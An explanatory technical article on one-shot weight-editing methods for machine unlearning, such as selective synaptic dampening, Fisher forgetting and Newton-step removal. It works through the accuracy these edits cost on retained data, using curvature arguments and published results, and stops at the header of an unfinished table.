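# One-shot weight edits for machine unlearning, and the accuracy they cost without repair training

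## What a one-shot unlearning edit is and how its cost is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. A one-shot edit is a fast way to attempt this. An engineer uses the model and the data to compute a change to the model's weights, then applies it without further training to repair any damage. The damage usually shows up as lower accuracy on things the model should still do well, and the size of that loss largely determines whether the edit is worth using.

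A model's weights are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "ship". To set these numbers, a training program runs the model on examples and computes a loss (a score for how wrong the outputs are). It then computes the gradient (how the loss responds to a small change in each weight) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Fine-tuning is the same process, but it starts from a model that already works and usually uses less data. Each training example affects many weights and no weight belongs to one example, so deleting a record from the dataset after training doesn't change the model.

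The original reason for unlearning was legal. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, obliges an organisation to erase personal data "without undue delay" when, for instance, the person withdraws consent or the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some research. It is less settled how this applies to a model that has already learned from the data. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), advised that after an infringement regulators may order a developer to erase part of a dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. When judging whether such an order is proportionate, they may consider remedies such as retraining, as well as technical and financial feasibility.

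Privacy is no longer the only motive for unlearning. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) mentions correcting models trained on erroneous data, and developers of language models also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to build weapons.

### The retrained model as the reference

The forget set is the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The obvious way to remove that influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the standard reference for ideal unlearning because the forget set cannot have influenced it.

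Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) define unlearning formally in *MUBox*, a test platform for 23 unlearning methods. Training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples, so two retrained models will not match weight for weight, and the definition has to compare probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if it produces models with the same distribution as retraining. It is approximate if the probability of any outcome is at most e^ε times its probability under retraining, plus a small δ. Setting ε and δ to zero gives the exact case. Many of the edits that researchers apply to deep networks have no proven ε or δ, so measurement is the only way to judge them.

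Retraining is too expensive to repeat for every request. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, gives estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training programme for 2026 frontier models. A developer who retrains can skip the exploratory research, which cost far more than the final runs in Epoch AI's figures, but no company will repeat even the final run each time one person withdraws consent.

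*ESC* (2025) objects to using a retrained model as the reference, arguing that this focuses mostly on removing data and overlooks users who want knowledge removed. The objection has little force for erasure requests, which are about removing data. It matters more for hazardous knowledge, because a model retrained without certain documents may piece together the same facts from the remaining ones.

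In work on language models, the term "retain set" often covers much less than the rest of the training data. It is typically a held-out sample from the same domain as the forget set, according to *SHRED* (2026), whose own method does not use one. *CURaTE* (2026) lists sizes from 150 examples up to 3,800 for TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. A sample that small can protect and test only a small part of what a language model knows.

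### What counts as a one-shot edit

*GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) gives a clear example of a one-shot edit to a language model. The method picks a weight matrix W, runs the model on forget and retain examples to record the inputs to W, solves a single equation for a second matrix P, and replaces W with W + P. An edit is one-shot if it is computed without a training loop, even if the calculation uses retain examples, as it does here.

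Edit size is how much the edit changes the weights. It can be measured by the norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of P, or by the share of weights that changed. Edit strength is the setting the user adjusts to make the edit larger or smaller. In GROM, it is a multiplier, β, on how hard the edit pushes down the logits (the raw scores from which a model picks its answer) of the words to forget. With everything else fixed, doubling β doubles every entry of P. A separate term in the equation penalises large P. In other methods, edit strength is a threshold that determines how many weights the edit changes, and edit size varies much less regularly with the setting.

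The two ways of expressing edit size can give very different results. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) tests a deliberately trivial edit on image classifiers. The edit zeroes the 512 weights that feed the output for one class and sets that output's bias, a constant added to its score, to −10,000. It changes only 513 of the network's roughly 11 million weights, so it is tiny by share but huge by norm.

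Most unlearning research uses fine-tuning instead. Gradient ascent, for example, raises the loss on the forget set step by step, and many methods alternate this with ordinary training on retained data. Such methods are slow. Batorski and colleagues report that GROM was up to about 180 times faster than SimNPO, a fine-tuning method. But when fine-tuning includes retained data, a step that harms those examples raises their loss, and the next steps tend to lower it. A one-shot edit has no later steps to correct such damage.

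At the other extreme, an output filter leaves the weights unchanged and blocks unwanted answers before they reach the user, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. The EDPB lists output filters separately from techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training. The trivial edit with the −10,000 bias blurs this distinction because it is in effect a filter written into the weights. It still counts as a one-shot edit, since the definition covers only how the change is made, not how deeply the model forgets.

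GROM is one of several borderline cases. It can edit several neighbouring layers in turn. Changing an early layer alters the inputs to later ones, so the program reruns the model after each edit before solving for the next. This still counts as a one-shot edit because each layer is solved for directly, once, and no later step corrects the result.

UnAct is harder to classify. It finds the internal units that respond most strongly to the forget images, shrinks the weights going into and out of them, and repeats the procedure on the edited model, for 20 rounds in two of the three main settings. Calling this loop "one-shot" is a stretch, but it belongs here because the rounds compute no loss or gradient and use no retained data. Later rounds therefore can't detect whether earlier ones damaged something worth keeping.

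*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) uses repair training, which is fine-tuning on retained data after an edit to restore lost accuracy. After changing the weights, the method trains the model on a subset of the retained data to imitate the outputs of its own earlier version, a technique known as distillation. The paper describes its deletion step as a single model edit and as "retrain-free", by which it means only that the model is not retrained from scratch. Accuracy figures taken after distillation reflect both the edit and the repair, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost from the edit alone.

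### Measuring what an edit removes and what it costs

Retain accuracy is accuracy on the data or classes to keep, and forget accuracy is accuracy on those to forget. Numbers with the same label can mean different things in different papers. Muizz and colleagues measure both on test images of the retained and forgotten classes, whereas Li and colleagues measure retain accuracy on the retained training data and report "forgetting accuracy" as a gap from the retrained model. For language models, the counterpart of retain accuracy is utility, a score for the abilities that should survive. A collapse is a fall in retain accuracy or utility to near chance or near zero.

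The right value for forget accuracy depends on the forget set. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes class-wise forgetting, where every training example of a class is removed, from forgetting a random subset. A model retrained without any ships never predicts "ship", so the target for a whole class is 0%. The target for a random subset is much higher, because a model can classify a deleted photograph of a ship using what it learned from other ships. In one test by Vahedifar and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the retrained model still classified 69.5% of the deleted images correctly, so an edit that reduced accuracy on those images to zero would have far overshot the target.

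Muizz and colleagues combine the two accuracies into a distance to the retrained model, in percentage points:

distance = |retain accuracy − retrained model's retain accuracy| + |forget accuracy − retrained model's forget accuracy|

A distance of zero means that the edited model matches the retrained one on both counts.

Their experiments with a vision transformer that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes show why both terms are needed. They used selective synaptic dampening, a one-shot edit that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, to remove five of the classes, one at a time. Each removal started from a fresh copy of the network and used the same settings. The table gives the results for three of the five classes, and averages over all five for the untouched and retrained models.

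| Model | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Distance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Untouched | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Edited to forget birds | 98.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Edited to forget airplanes | 98.1 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Edited to forget ships | 9.6 | 0.0 | 88.5 |

The edit for ships wrecked the network, even though its forget accuracy of 0.0% is the best of the three, compared with 1.6% for birds. Its retain accuracy is only 9.6%. A program that answered "truck" to every picture would have the same forget accuracy and score slightly higher on the nine remaining classes, at 11.1%. The distance reflects this failure because it includes retain accuracy. The model retrained without ships has a retain accuracy of about 98.1%, so the distance for ships is |9.6 − 98.1| + |0.0 − 0.0| = 88.5. For birds, the retain gap of about 0.2 and the forget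 gap of 1.6 add up to 1.8.

A large distance can mean that the edit did almost nothing or that it did far too much. In the table, an untouched network scores 98.1 and a destroyed one scores 88.5. Averaging makes the distance even harder to interpret. The method's mean distance over all five classes was 33.7 points, which combines one collapse with classes that the edit only partly removed, and is not representative of any of them. Retain accuracy for each class is the first number to look at when measuring the accuracy lost after an edit.

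On CIFAR-10 with a different network, the trivial edit with the −10,000 bias came within 0.09 points of retraining, level with the best real method in the comparison. Muizz and colleagues therefore treat a small distance from retraining as evidence that the model no longer predicts the class, but not as proof that the class has been removed from the network.

Measuring the distance requires the same retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. On small image sets, researchers can still retrain. Muizz and colleagues retrained a network for each forgotten class and tried 90 to 100 settings per method on their convolutional network (an older type of image classifier), keeping the one with the lowest average distance as the operating point. When a whole class is forgotten, the settings can also be chosen without a retrained model, because the target for forget accuracy is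 already known to be zero. One can keep the settings that reach zero and choose the one with the highest retain accuracy. This rule picked the same operating point in eight of nine cases. It does not work for scattered records, where the 69.5% target could be found only by retraining. Published accuracy losses are measured at a chosen operating point, so a user who searches less carefully should expect larger ones.

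Accuracy records whether the model still gives the right label. Membership inference tests for a subtler trace: an attacker looks at the model's outputs, such as how confident they are, and guesses whether a given record was in the training data. In the version that Muizz and colleagues use, the attack flagged 90.4% of the forget images as training data in the original CIFAR-10 network and 30.4% in the retrained one. After each of the three one-shot edits they compared, the figure was below 1%. That looks like a triumph until one remembers that the target is 30.4%, and the researchers decline to rank methods by it. (Li and colleagues count the records that the attack labels as unseen, so in their tables a higher score is better.)

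An average over many records can also hide individuals who remain exposed. Vahedifar and colleagues therefore attack record by record. They train 16 extra models, put each forgotten record into the training data of exactly half of them, apply the same unlearning method to all 16, and check which half the model under attack resembles more when it classifies that record. The attack scores about 50 when it does no better than guessing and 100 when it always separates the unlearned model from a retrained one. On the CIFAR-100 test with the 69.5% target, the fine-tuning method SalUn had a forget accuracy of 74.9%, close to the target, yet the attack scored 89.5 against it. *Learning with Unlearning* had a forget accuracy of 95.6%, which looks like hardly any forgetting, but the attack scored only 55.1. Although this comparison favors the researchers' own method, it still shows that a forget accuracy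 close to the retrained model's is weak evidence that a single record's trace has been removed.

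## Why damage depends on the size and direction of the edit

In the test on birds and ships, edits with the same settings left one copy of a network almost unharmed and wrecked another. This is less surprising given how the loss changes around the trained weights, since a short move in one direction can do far more damage than a long move in another.

### The cost of moving the weights

The retain loss is the loss on the retain set. Suppose an edit adds a list of changes, d, to the weights. If d is small, calculus gives an approximation for the effect on the retain loss:

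change in retain loss ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

In the first term, g is the gradient of the retain loss, and g·d is the sum of each weight's change times the slope of the loss for that weight. Training runs until small steps no longer lower the loss much, so the slopes are close to zero and this term is small. Most of the damage therefore comes from the second term, which depends on curvature.

H is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column per weight. Each entry measures how the slope of the loss with respect to one weight changes as that weight (on the diagonal) or another weight (off the diagonal) moves. A large diagonal entry means the loss climbs steeply on both sides of the weight's current value, as in a narrow valley, while a small one means the valley is wide. A network with 11 million weights has a Hessian of about 121 trillion entries, so every practical method for deep networks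 has to avoid computing the full table.

Because the edit d appears twice in the second term, the damage grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, so doubling the edit roughly quadruples the damage.

A model with two weights shows the effect of direction. Suppose the retain loss has zero gradient and a curvature of 100 along the first weight (the sharp axis) and 1 along the second (the flat axis). Moving the first weight by a and the second by b then raises the retain loss by ½(100a² + b²).

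| Edit | Change on sharp axis | Change on flat axis | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, along the sharp axis | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Length 1, along the flat axis | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Length 1, tilted 10° from the flat axis | 0.17 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Length 2, tilted 10° from the flat axis | 0.35 | 1.97 | 8.0 |

The tilt moves the sharp weight by only 0.17, but that movement causes about three quarters of the damage in the third row. Doubling the tilted edit raises the damage to 16 times that of the original flat edit. Engineers still have to limit the size of an edit in a nearly harmless direction, because the unwanted movement caused by any error in direction grows with the edit.

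The formula describes loss, which is only loosely related to retain accuracy. A classifier labels an image correctly as long as the right label has the highest score. If "truck" wins by a wide margin on an image of a truck, an edit can narrow that margin, and so raise the loss, without changing the answer. Once an edit is large enough to eliminate the typical margin, many answers can change at nearly the same edit size.

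### Comparing curvature on the two sets

The original training data included the forget set, so the loss on that set (the forget loss) is near its minimum, like the loss on the other data. Its gradient is therefore small, and a weak guide for the most obvious edit, which is to move the weights in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code* (Yamashita, Yamada and Shibata, 2024) reports gradients this small in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Across five layers, the gradient was between 0.000012 and 0.000036 for the class to forget and about 0.00001 for the other classes.

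Because the slope is so small, moving the weights by d or by −d raises the forget loss by about the same amount, so curvature is a better guide to choosing the edit. A good edit moves the weights where the forget loss curves sharply and the retain loss is nearly flat. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2024) reaches a similar rule from a different starting point. It derives the update that brings a model's outputs closer to the retrained model's while changing its outputs on retained data as little as possible. In the resulting formula, the Hessian of the forget loss amplifies changes that matter for forgetting, and the inverse of the retain Hessian damps changes that would hurt performance on retained data.

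Most methods replace these Hessians with the diagonal Fisher information, which has one value per weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p / ∂wᵢ)²

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a label, and the average is over examples and over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Some methods use the true labels instead. A weight has a high value if a small change to it changes the model's predictions a lot. Near a good fit, the value is close to the curvature along that weight. Computing the value requires only first derivatives, which training software already provides.

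The diagonal leaves out every interaction between weights. Suppose we rotate the two-weight model by 45 degrees, so that the sharp direction moves both weights up together and the flat direction moves one up and the other down. Each weight on its own now has a curvature of 50.5. Using only the diagonal, we would estimate the damage from any edit of length 1 at about 25, but the true damage still ranges from 0.5 in the flat direction to 50 in the sharp one.

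Yamashita and colleagues build a one-shot edit on the comparison of Fisher values. During training they replace 10% to 30% of the images with mnemonic codes. Each code is a fixed pattern of random noise that stands for one class and carries its label. To forget a class later, the program computes Fisher values from the codes alone, which takes one gradient per class instead of a pass through the dataset. It then moves each weight in proportion to this ratio:

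Fisher value for the class to forget ÷ average Fisher value for the other classes

If one weight has values of 10 and 1, and another has values of 10 and 100, their ratios are 10 and 0.1, so the first moves 100 times as far. The ratio doesn't show whether to increase or decrease a weight, because the loss rises in both directions. The program therefore tries adding all the changes and subtracting them all, and keeps the version that does better on the codes. A multiplier on the ratio and a cap on the largest change in each layer determine the strength of the edit.

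On CIFAR-10, the edited network misclassified every test image of the forgotten class and kept 94.4% accuracy on the others. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the edit took between 9 and 29 seconds. Two convolutional networks lost no accuracy on the retained classes. A transformer's accuracy on those classes fell from 78.8% to 75.3%, and it still recognised 8% of the forgotten images. These ImageNet figures exclude the effects of earlier fine-tuning. The networks had not seen any codes in their original training, so Yamashita and colleagues first fine-tuned them on the codes for up to 2.4 hours, which lowered their accuracy by 1.5 to 2.3 points. They also found that the method has difficulty forgetting several classes at once.

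### The step towards the retrained weights

Unlearning aims to reach the weights that retraining without the forget data would produce. Raising the forget loss is only a proxy for that aim. For simple models, one can estimate the retrained weights directly.

At a minimum of the full training loss, the slopes from the two sets cancel. If g_f is the gradient of the forget loss, and both losses are sums over examples, then g = −g_f. The retain gradient is therefore small but usually not exactly zero, and the trained weights lie slightly away from the point that minimises the retain loss alone. In a model with a single minimum, retraining would end at that point. To estimate where it is, we look for the d that makes g·d + ½ dᵀHd as low as possible. The slope of this expression is g + Hd, and setting it to zero gives

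d = −H⁻¹g = H⁻¹g_f

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the retain Hessian. This is a Newton step. It divides the push along each axis by the curvature there. If g_f is 1 along both axes of the original two-weight model, the Newton step moves the sharp weight by 0.01 and the flat weight by 1, and the retain loss falls by about 0.5. An edit of the same length straight up the forget gradient would move each weight by 0.71 and raise the retain loss by about 24.

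The Newton step also has a correct size. Multiplying it by s leaves the retain loss above its minimum by an amount proportional to (s − 1)². At s = 2, the edit overshoots, and the excess loss equals that of the untouched model (s = 0). At s = 5, the excess is 16 times as large. Increasing s beyond 1 to forget more therefore moves the model away from the retrained one.

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses this step in certified removal, a method with a proven guarantee. In least-squares regression, the loss is exactly quadratic and H is the same everywhere, so one step gives the retrained weights. In logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no classification, the curvature changes along the step and some gradient remains. Guo and colleagues prove that this remaining gradient is at most proportional to the square of the step's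 length. The worst-case bound grows with m² if a program removes m records in one batch, but only with m if it removes them one at a time and computes a fresh Hessian for each. For ten records, the bound is about 100 times the single-record bound if they are removed in one batch, and 10 times if they are removed one at a time.

Removing some records takes a larger weight edit than removing others. In a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits needed the largest edits and typical ones the smallest.

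Even a tiny trace of a deleted record can reveal that the record was in the training data. For example, if a weight is non-zero only when the record was in the data, shrinking that weight to 0.001 still reveals it. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to mask traces up to a fixed total. With each deletion, the program adds a bound on the new trace to a running sum, and it retrains from scratch once the sum exceeds that total.

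With Guo and colleagues' method, the accuracy loss comes before anyone requests a deletion. For a linear scene classifier using features from a separate, publicly trained network, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. In return, the model could support more than 10,000 removals before retraining. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. The guarantee holds for linear models with convex losses (losses shaped like a single bowl), and Guo and colleagues say the method does not support the non-convex losses of ordinary deep networks.

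*Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) compares two versions of the Newton step on six datasets. The version that computes the gradient from the remaining data came closer to retrained models in its accuracy on the deleted records, but the version that uses the deleted data was faster. The trade-offs were much sharper for worst-case deletions than for random ones, so testing only random deletions can make an edit look safer than it is.

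The influence function is a variant that takes even less computation. It uses the Hessian of all the training data instead of the retain Hessian, so a developer can invert one matrix and reuse it for every request. The resulting step is often too short. When one record is removed from a least-squares model, for example, the step has exactly the right direction but not enough length, most of all for records with unusual features. Scaling up an influence-function step somewhat is therefore justified, unlike scaling up a full Newton step.

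*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives the size of these errors for logistic regression with n records, p normally distributed features and k random deletions, where p and k are both much smaller than √n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average distance between the Newton step's result and the retrained weights scales as kp/n², so doubling the training set cuts it to about a quarter. When p is much larger than k, the influence function's error is about √(p/k) times the Newton step's, or roughly ten times as large when there are 100 times as many features as deletions.

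Deep networks, which often have more weights than training examples, lie far outside this range. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies regression models in which the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of records. In these models, one Newton step cannot reliably remove even one record. The method has to add noise to hide the leftover error, and the total noise grows with the number of weights, which makes predictions worse. A second Newton step, computed at the updated weights, makes the leftover error small enough as long as the number of deleted records stays fixed.

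Estimating the Hessian from a small sample of the retain set adds another error. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, analyse this case for squared loss. Their bound on the total error is the error that retraining would have anyway plus an unlearning cost, which is proportional to

share of data forgotten × discrepancy between the two sets × √(p / size of the retained sample)

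The discrepancy is the distance between the weights that fit the forget data best and those that fit the retained data best. Forgetting twice the share of data doubles the accuracy loss, and quadrupling the retained sample halves it. Xie and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no method with the same information can improve on the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. A better edit formula therefore can't make up for retained data the developer no longer has.

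### Fisher forgetting

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, tried to apply the Newton step to deep networks, using the diagonal Fisher information in place of the Hessian. They found this approximation too poor for a full step but good enough to decide where random noise would do the least harm. Their method, Fisher forgetting, therefore skips the step and only adds noise to the weights. The noise on each weight has a typical size proportional to F^(−1/4), where F is the weight's Fisher value on the retain set.

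A sharp weight with a Fisher value of 100 receives about a third as much noise as a flat weight with a value of 1, but it still causes ten times as much expected damage. With equal noise, it would cause 100 times as much. The noise is meant to destroy information needed only for the forget set. Since the method doesn't move the weights towards their retrained values, it relies on the original and retrained models already being close.

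In the researchers' own tests, the damage was moderate. Forgetting a whole CIFAR-10 class raised the error on retained training images from 0% to 2.6%. Forgetting just 100 images of one class raised that error to 8.0%. It also raised the error on test images from 14.4% to 19.8%, compared with 14.6% for a retrained network.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, had much worse results with the same method.

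| Data to forget | Retain accuracy after Fisher forgetting (%) | Retain accuracy after retraining (%) | Time for Fisher forgetting (s) | Time for retraining (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random images, 10 classes | 12.7 | 91.5 | 3,225 | 308 |
| One class of 20 | 5.8 | 82.1 | 5,871 | 441 |
| One class of 100 | 1.2 | 72.8 | 28,744 | 1,805 |

Accuracy on the retained data fell to near chance in all three tests, and the edit took over ten times as long as the retraining it was supposed to avoid. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of classes, as it would if the program computed a separate gradient for every possible label of every image, which the strict definition of Fisher information requires.

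Yet Yamashita and colleagues, using the same type of network as Foster and colleagues, report that Fisher forgetting kept retain accuracy at 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and cut forget accuracy to 3.7%. A difference in noise strength is a plausible explanation. In Golatkar and colleagues' formula, the setting λ controls the noise, and the expected damage grows with the square root of λ, so setting it 100 times too high should cause about ten times the damage, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. The collapses therefore show how badly the method can go wrong with poorly chosen settings, but not that every use of it ruins a network.

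The Fisher approach's slowness is easier to avoid. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) describes an influence-based method that unlearned a random 5% of the training data about as effectively, in several orders of magnitude less time.

### Where the approximation fails

Everything so far assumes that the curvature measured at the trained weights stays the same along the edit. For a large step, this is often wrong. Huang and colleagues criticise an unlearning method for image generators for using the original model's Fisher values throughout, which lets errors build up as the weights move. Their own method avoids this by repeatedly fine-tuning on retained data. A one-shot edit has to be small enough for the first measurement to remain useful.

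Even when the approximation is accurate, an edit can damage the retained data if both sets rely on the same features. A network may use the same edge and texture detectors for ships and trucks. If the forget loss in the two-weight model also had curvatures of 100 and 1, every edit would raise both losses equally, whatever its direction. Foster and colleagues point out that so many weights matter to both sets that zeroing every weight with a non-zero Fisher value on the forget set would be catastrophic for the retained data. Selective synaptic dampening is designed to avoid this by changing only weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set.

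Depth also causes errors, because changing an early layer alters the inputs to all later layers, whose weights were fitted to the old inputs. The full Hessian includes pairwise interactions between layers, which can be large, but a diagonal approximation omits them. If each of 20 layers amplifies its input by 10% more than before, and nothing rescales the signal, the output is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as strong. Adding up the 20 separate changes would predict a factor of only 3.

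Many image networks rescale signals between layers using batch normalisation. During training, the network records the mean and spread of the signals at each of these points, then uses them to standardise new signals after training. An edit to earlier weights shifts the signals but doesn't update the stored statistics. If signals that used to average 1 now average 3, the network still subtracts 1, and the next layer receives values centred on 2 instead of 0. Retraining would update both the weights and the statistics, but a formula for d covers only the weights. Golatkar and colleagues kept the statistics from pre-training fixed during fine-tuning to simplify their analysis, so their results provide little evidence of how much this mismatch reduces accuracy in a normally trained network.

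## Shrinking the weights that matter most to the forgotten data

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) is the edit that did little damage to the network made to forget birds but ruined the one made to forget ships. Foster and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a faster and safer replacement for Fisher forgetting. SSD shrinks only the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. It doesn't add noise or estimate the weights that retraining would produce.

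### How SSD chooses and shrinks weights

SSD measures a weight's importance by its diagonal Fisher value, the average squared gradient over a set of examples. The edit has four steps:

1. Compute each weight's importance on all the training data (its full importance).
2. Compute its importance on the forget set (its forget importance).
3. Select every weight whose forget importance is more than α times its full importance.
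4. Multiply each selected weight by min(λ × full importance ÷ forget importance, 1).

Lowering α shrinks more weights, and lowering λ shrinks those weights further. The cap at 1 prevents the edit from enlarging a weight, which could otherwise happen only if λ were greater than α.

Measuring each weight's importance over the full training set takes only one pass, after which a developer can delete the training data and keep one number per weight. Comparing the forget set with the retain set would be more natural, but it would need a new pass through the retained data for every request. Importance over the full training set is nearly identical to importance over the retain set as long as the forget set is small.

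Here are three invented weights, with λ = 1:

| Weight | Value | Full importance | Forget importance | Ratio | Multiplier if selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 8 | 40 | 0.025 |
| B | −0.80 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.20 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |

At α = 10, only A passes the threshold, and it shrinks to 0.0125. Lowering α brings in the others:

| α | New A | New B | New C | Edit size (norm) | Estimated rise in loss |
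|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0125 | −0.80 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | −0.16 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | −0.16 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

The last column estimates the damage as the sum of ½ × importance × change² over the three weights, using full importance as the curvature. From the top row to the bottom, the edit size doubles but the estimated damage grows almost fiftyfold, because lowering α adds weights that matter more to the rest of the data. The edit also grows in jumps. Lowering α from 10 to 6 changes nothing, but lowering it to just below 5 adds B.

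Useful values of α also have a ceiling. Full importance is an average that includes the forget set, so if the forget set is a share s of the training data, no weight's ratio of forget-set importance to full importance can exceed 1/s. One CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the data, so the ceiling is 10. In a search by Muizz and colleagues, SSD's average distance to the retrained model on CIFAR-10 was 0.3 points at α = 8 and 93.5 at α = 10, about the same as for an untouched network. On CIFAR-20, which sorts the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes, the ceiling is 20, and the same jump came between 15 and 20. The ceiling is only approximate in their experiments because their code averages gradients over batches of images first, but it explains why a slightly higher α can turn a good setting into one that does nothing.

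### Why the weights shrink instead of going to zero

A simpler edit would set the selected weights to zero. Foster and colleagues rejected it because it treats a weight just over the threshold the same as one far more important to the forget set. To preserve accuracy on the retained data, a user would have to raise α so far that the model would forget little. Shrinking each weight in proportion to its ratio is meant to ease that trade-off.

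At the usual settings of α = 10 and λ = 1, only weights with a ratio above 10 are selected, and each is shrunk to less than a tenth of its original size. The change at the cutoff is therefore abrupt: a weight with a ratio of 9.9 keeps its full value, while one with a ratio of 10.1 loses 90% of it.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy depends on the fraction of each selected weight that remains. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, searched over α and λ while removing the rocket class from a CIFAR-100 network. They found that λ made little difference to accuracy except at λ = 0, where the selected weights are set to zero and accuracy dropped significantly. They suggest that a zeroed weight can act like a dead neuron. But it is hard to see why zeroing would have such a different effect, since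 at α = 10, a λ of 0.1 already leaves every selected weight with less than 1% of its value. The search also varied α, so it doesn't isolate the effect of zeroing.

### The first results

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million weights, and on a vision transformer with about 85 million. The table shows the results of four of their tests, with accuracies in per cent.

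| Network and forgotten data | Retain: untouched | Retain: SSD | Retain: retrained | Forget: SSD | Forget: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, rocket class of CIFAR-100 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Transformer, rocket class of CIFAR-100 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, rockets within a CIFAR-20 vehicle class | 82.5 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 2.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-18, 100 random CIFAR-10 images | 90.7 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 94.1 |

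This was a large improvement over Fisher forgetting, which had left the same kind of network near chance accuracy. Forgetting the rocket class changed only 1.7% of the weights in ResNet-18 and took 120 seconds, compared with 1,805 seconds for retraining. In a similar test, computing each weight's importance to the full training set took 84% of SSD's running time, but later requests can reuse the result.

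SSD loses 1.7 points of accuracy on retained classes compared with the untouched network, and this is the loss a user would see. It appears to gain 1.7 points when compared with the retrained ResNet-18 in the first row, because that network is less accurate on retained classes than the one it is supposed to replace.

Foster and colleagues tuned SSD's settings for these tests. They ran a 50-trial search for α and λ on two classes, one of them rockets, and then used α = 10 and λ = 1 for all the CIFAR tests with ResNet-18. They acknowledged that SSD does not guarantee forgetting and that, without a repair step, retain accuracy must eventually fall as requests accumulate. SSD nevertheless became a standard baseline. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses it with the same two values to forget single records.

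### Thresholds that do not transfer

The usual settings fail on some classes. In tests by Schoepf and colleagues, removing the class "baby" from the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 cut retain accuracy from 76.4% to 44.1%. When a transformer was edited to forget household electrical devices, a CIFAR-20 class, retain accuracy stayed at 95.8%, but the network still recognised 53.5% of the images it should have forgotten.

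Schoepf and colleagues describe a plateau of α values at which the model forgets the data without much damage. Its position depends on the task as well as the images. The plateau ran from about 10 to 80 for the CIFAR-100 rocket class, but from about 5 to 25 when the same pictures were part of a broader vehicle class.

Their adaptive version of SSD fixes λ at 1 and replaces the search for α with a rule:

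share of weights to change (%) = log(1 + share of data to forget (%))

The program sorts the weights by ratio and sets α to select this share of them. If the logarithm is natural, forgetting 1% of the data changes 0.7% of the weights, and forgetting 10% changes 2.4%. The share grows slowly because Schoepf and colleagues assume that similar images share many of the weights that memorise them.

The adaptive rule prevented both failures. It kept retain accuracy at 76.1% for "baby", and it reduced forget accuracy for electrical devices to zero while keeping 95.4% accuracy on the other classes. The loss of retain accuracy relative to ordinary SSD was usually small, though removing natural scenes from ResNet-18 left retain accuracy at 79.3% instead of 82.3%.

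Adaptive SSD did worse when a model retrained without the forgotten data could still classify some of it correctly. Pictures of the sea are one part of a CIFAR-20 class of natural scenes, and a ResNet-18 retrained without them still classified 91.5% of them correctly. Accuracy on these pictures was 75.4% after ordinary SSD and 34.2% after the adaptive version. The adaptive version was further from the retrained model, although Schoepf and colleagues call its result stronger unlearning.

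They also used the method to undo labelling errors. They deliberately mislabelled some training records, trained small networks to predict whether an order would arrive early, on time or late, and then used adaptive SSD to make the networks forget the mislabelled records. The results below are for their largest network, averaged over 100 random sets of errors.

| Mislabelled records (%) | Test accuracy before (%) | After adaptive SSD (%) | After one epoch of fine-tuning instead (%) |
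|---|---|---|---|
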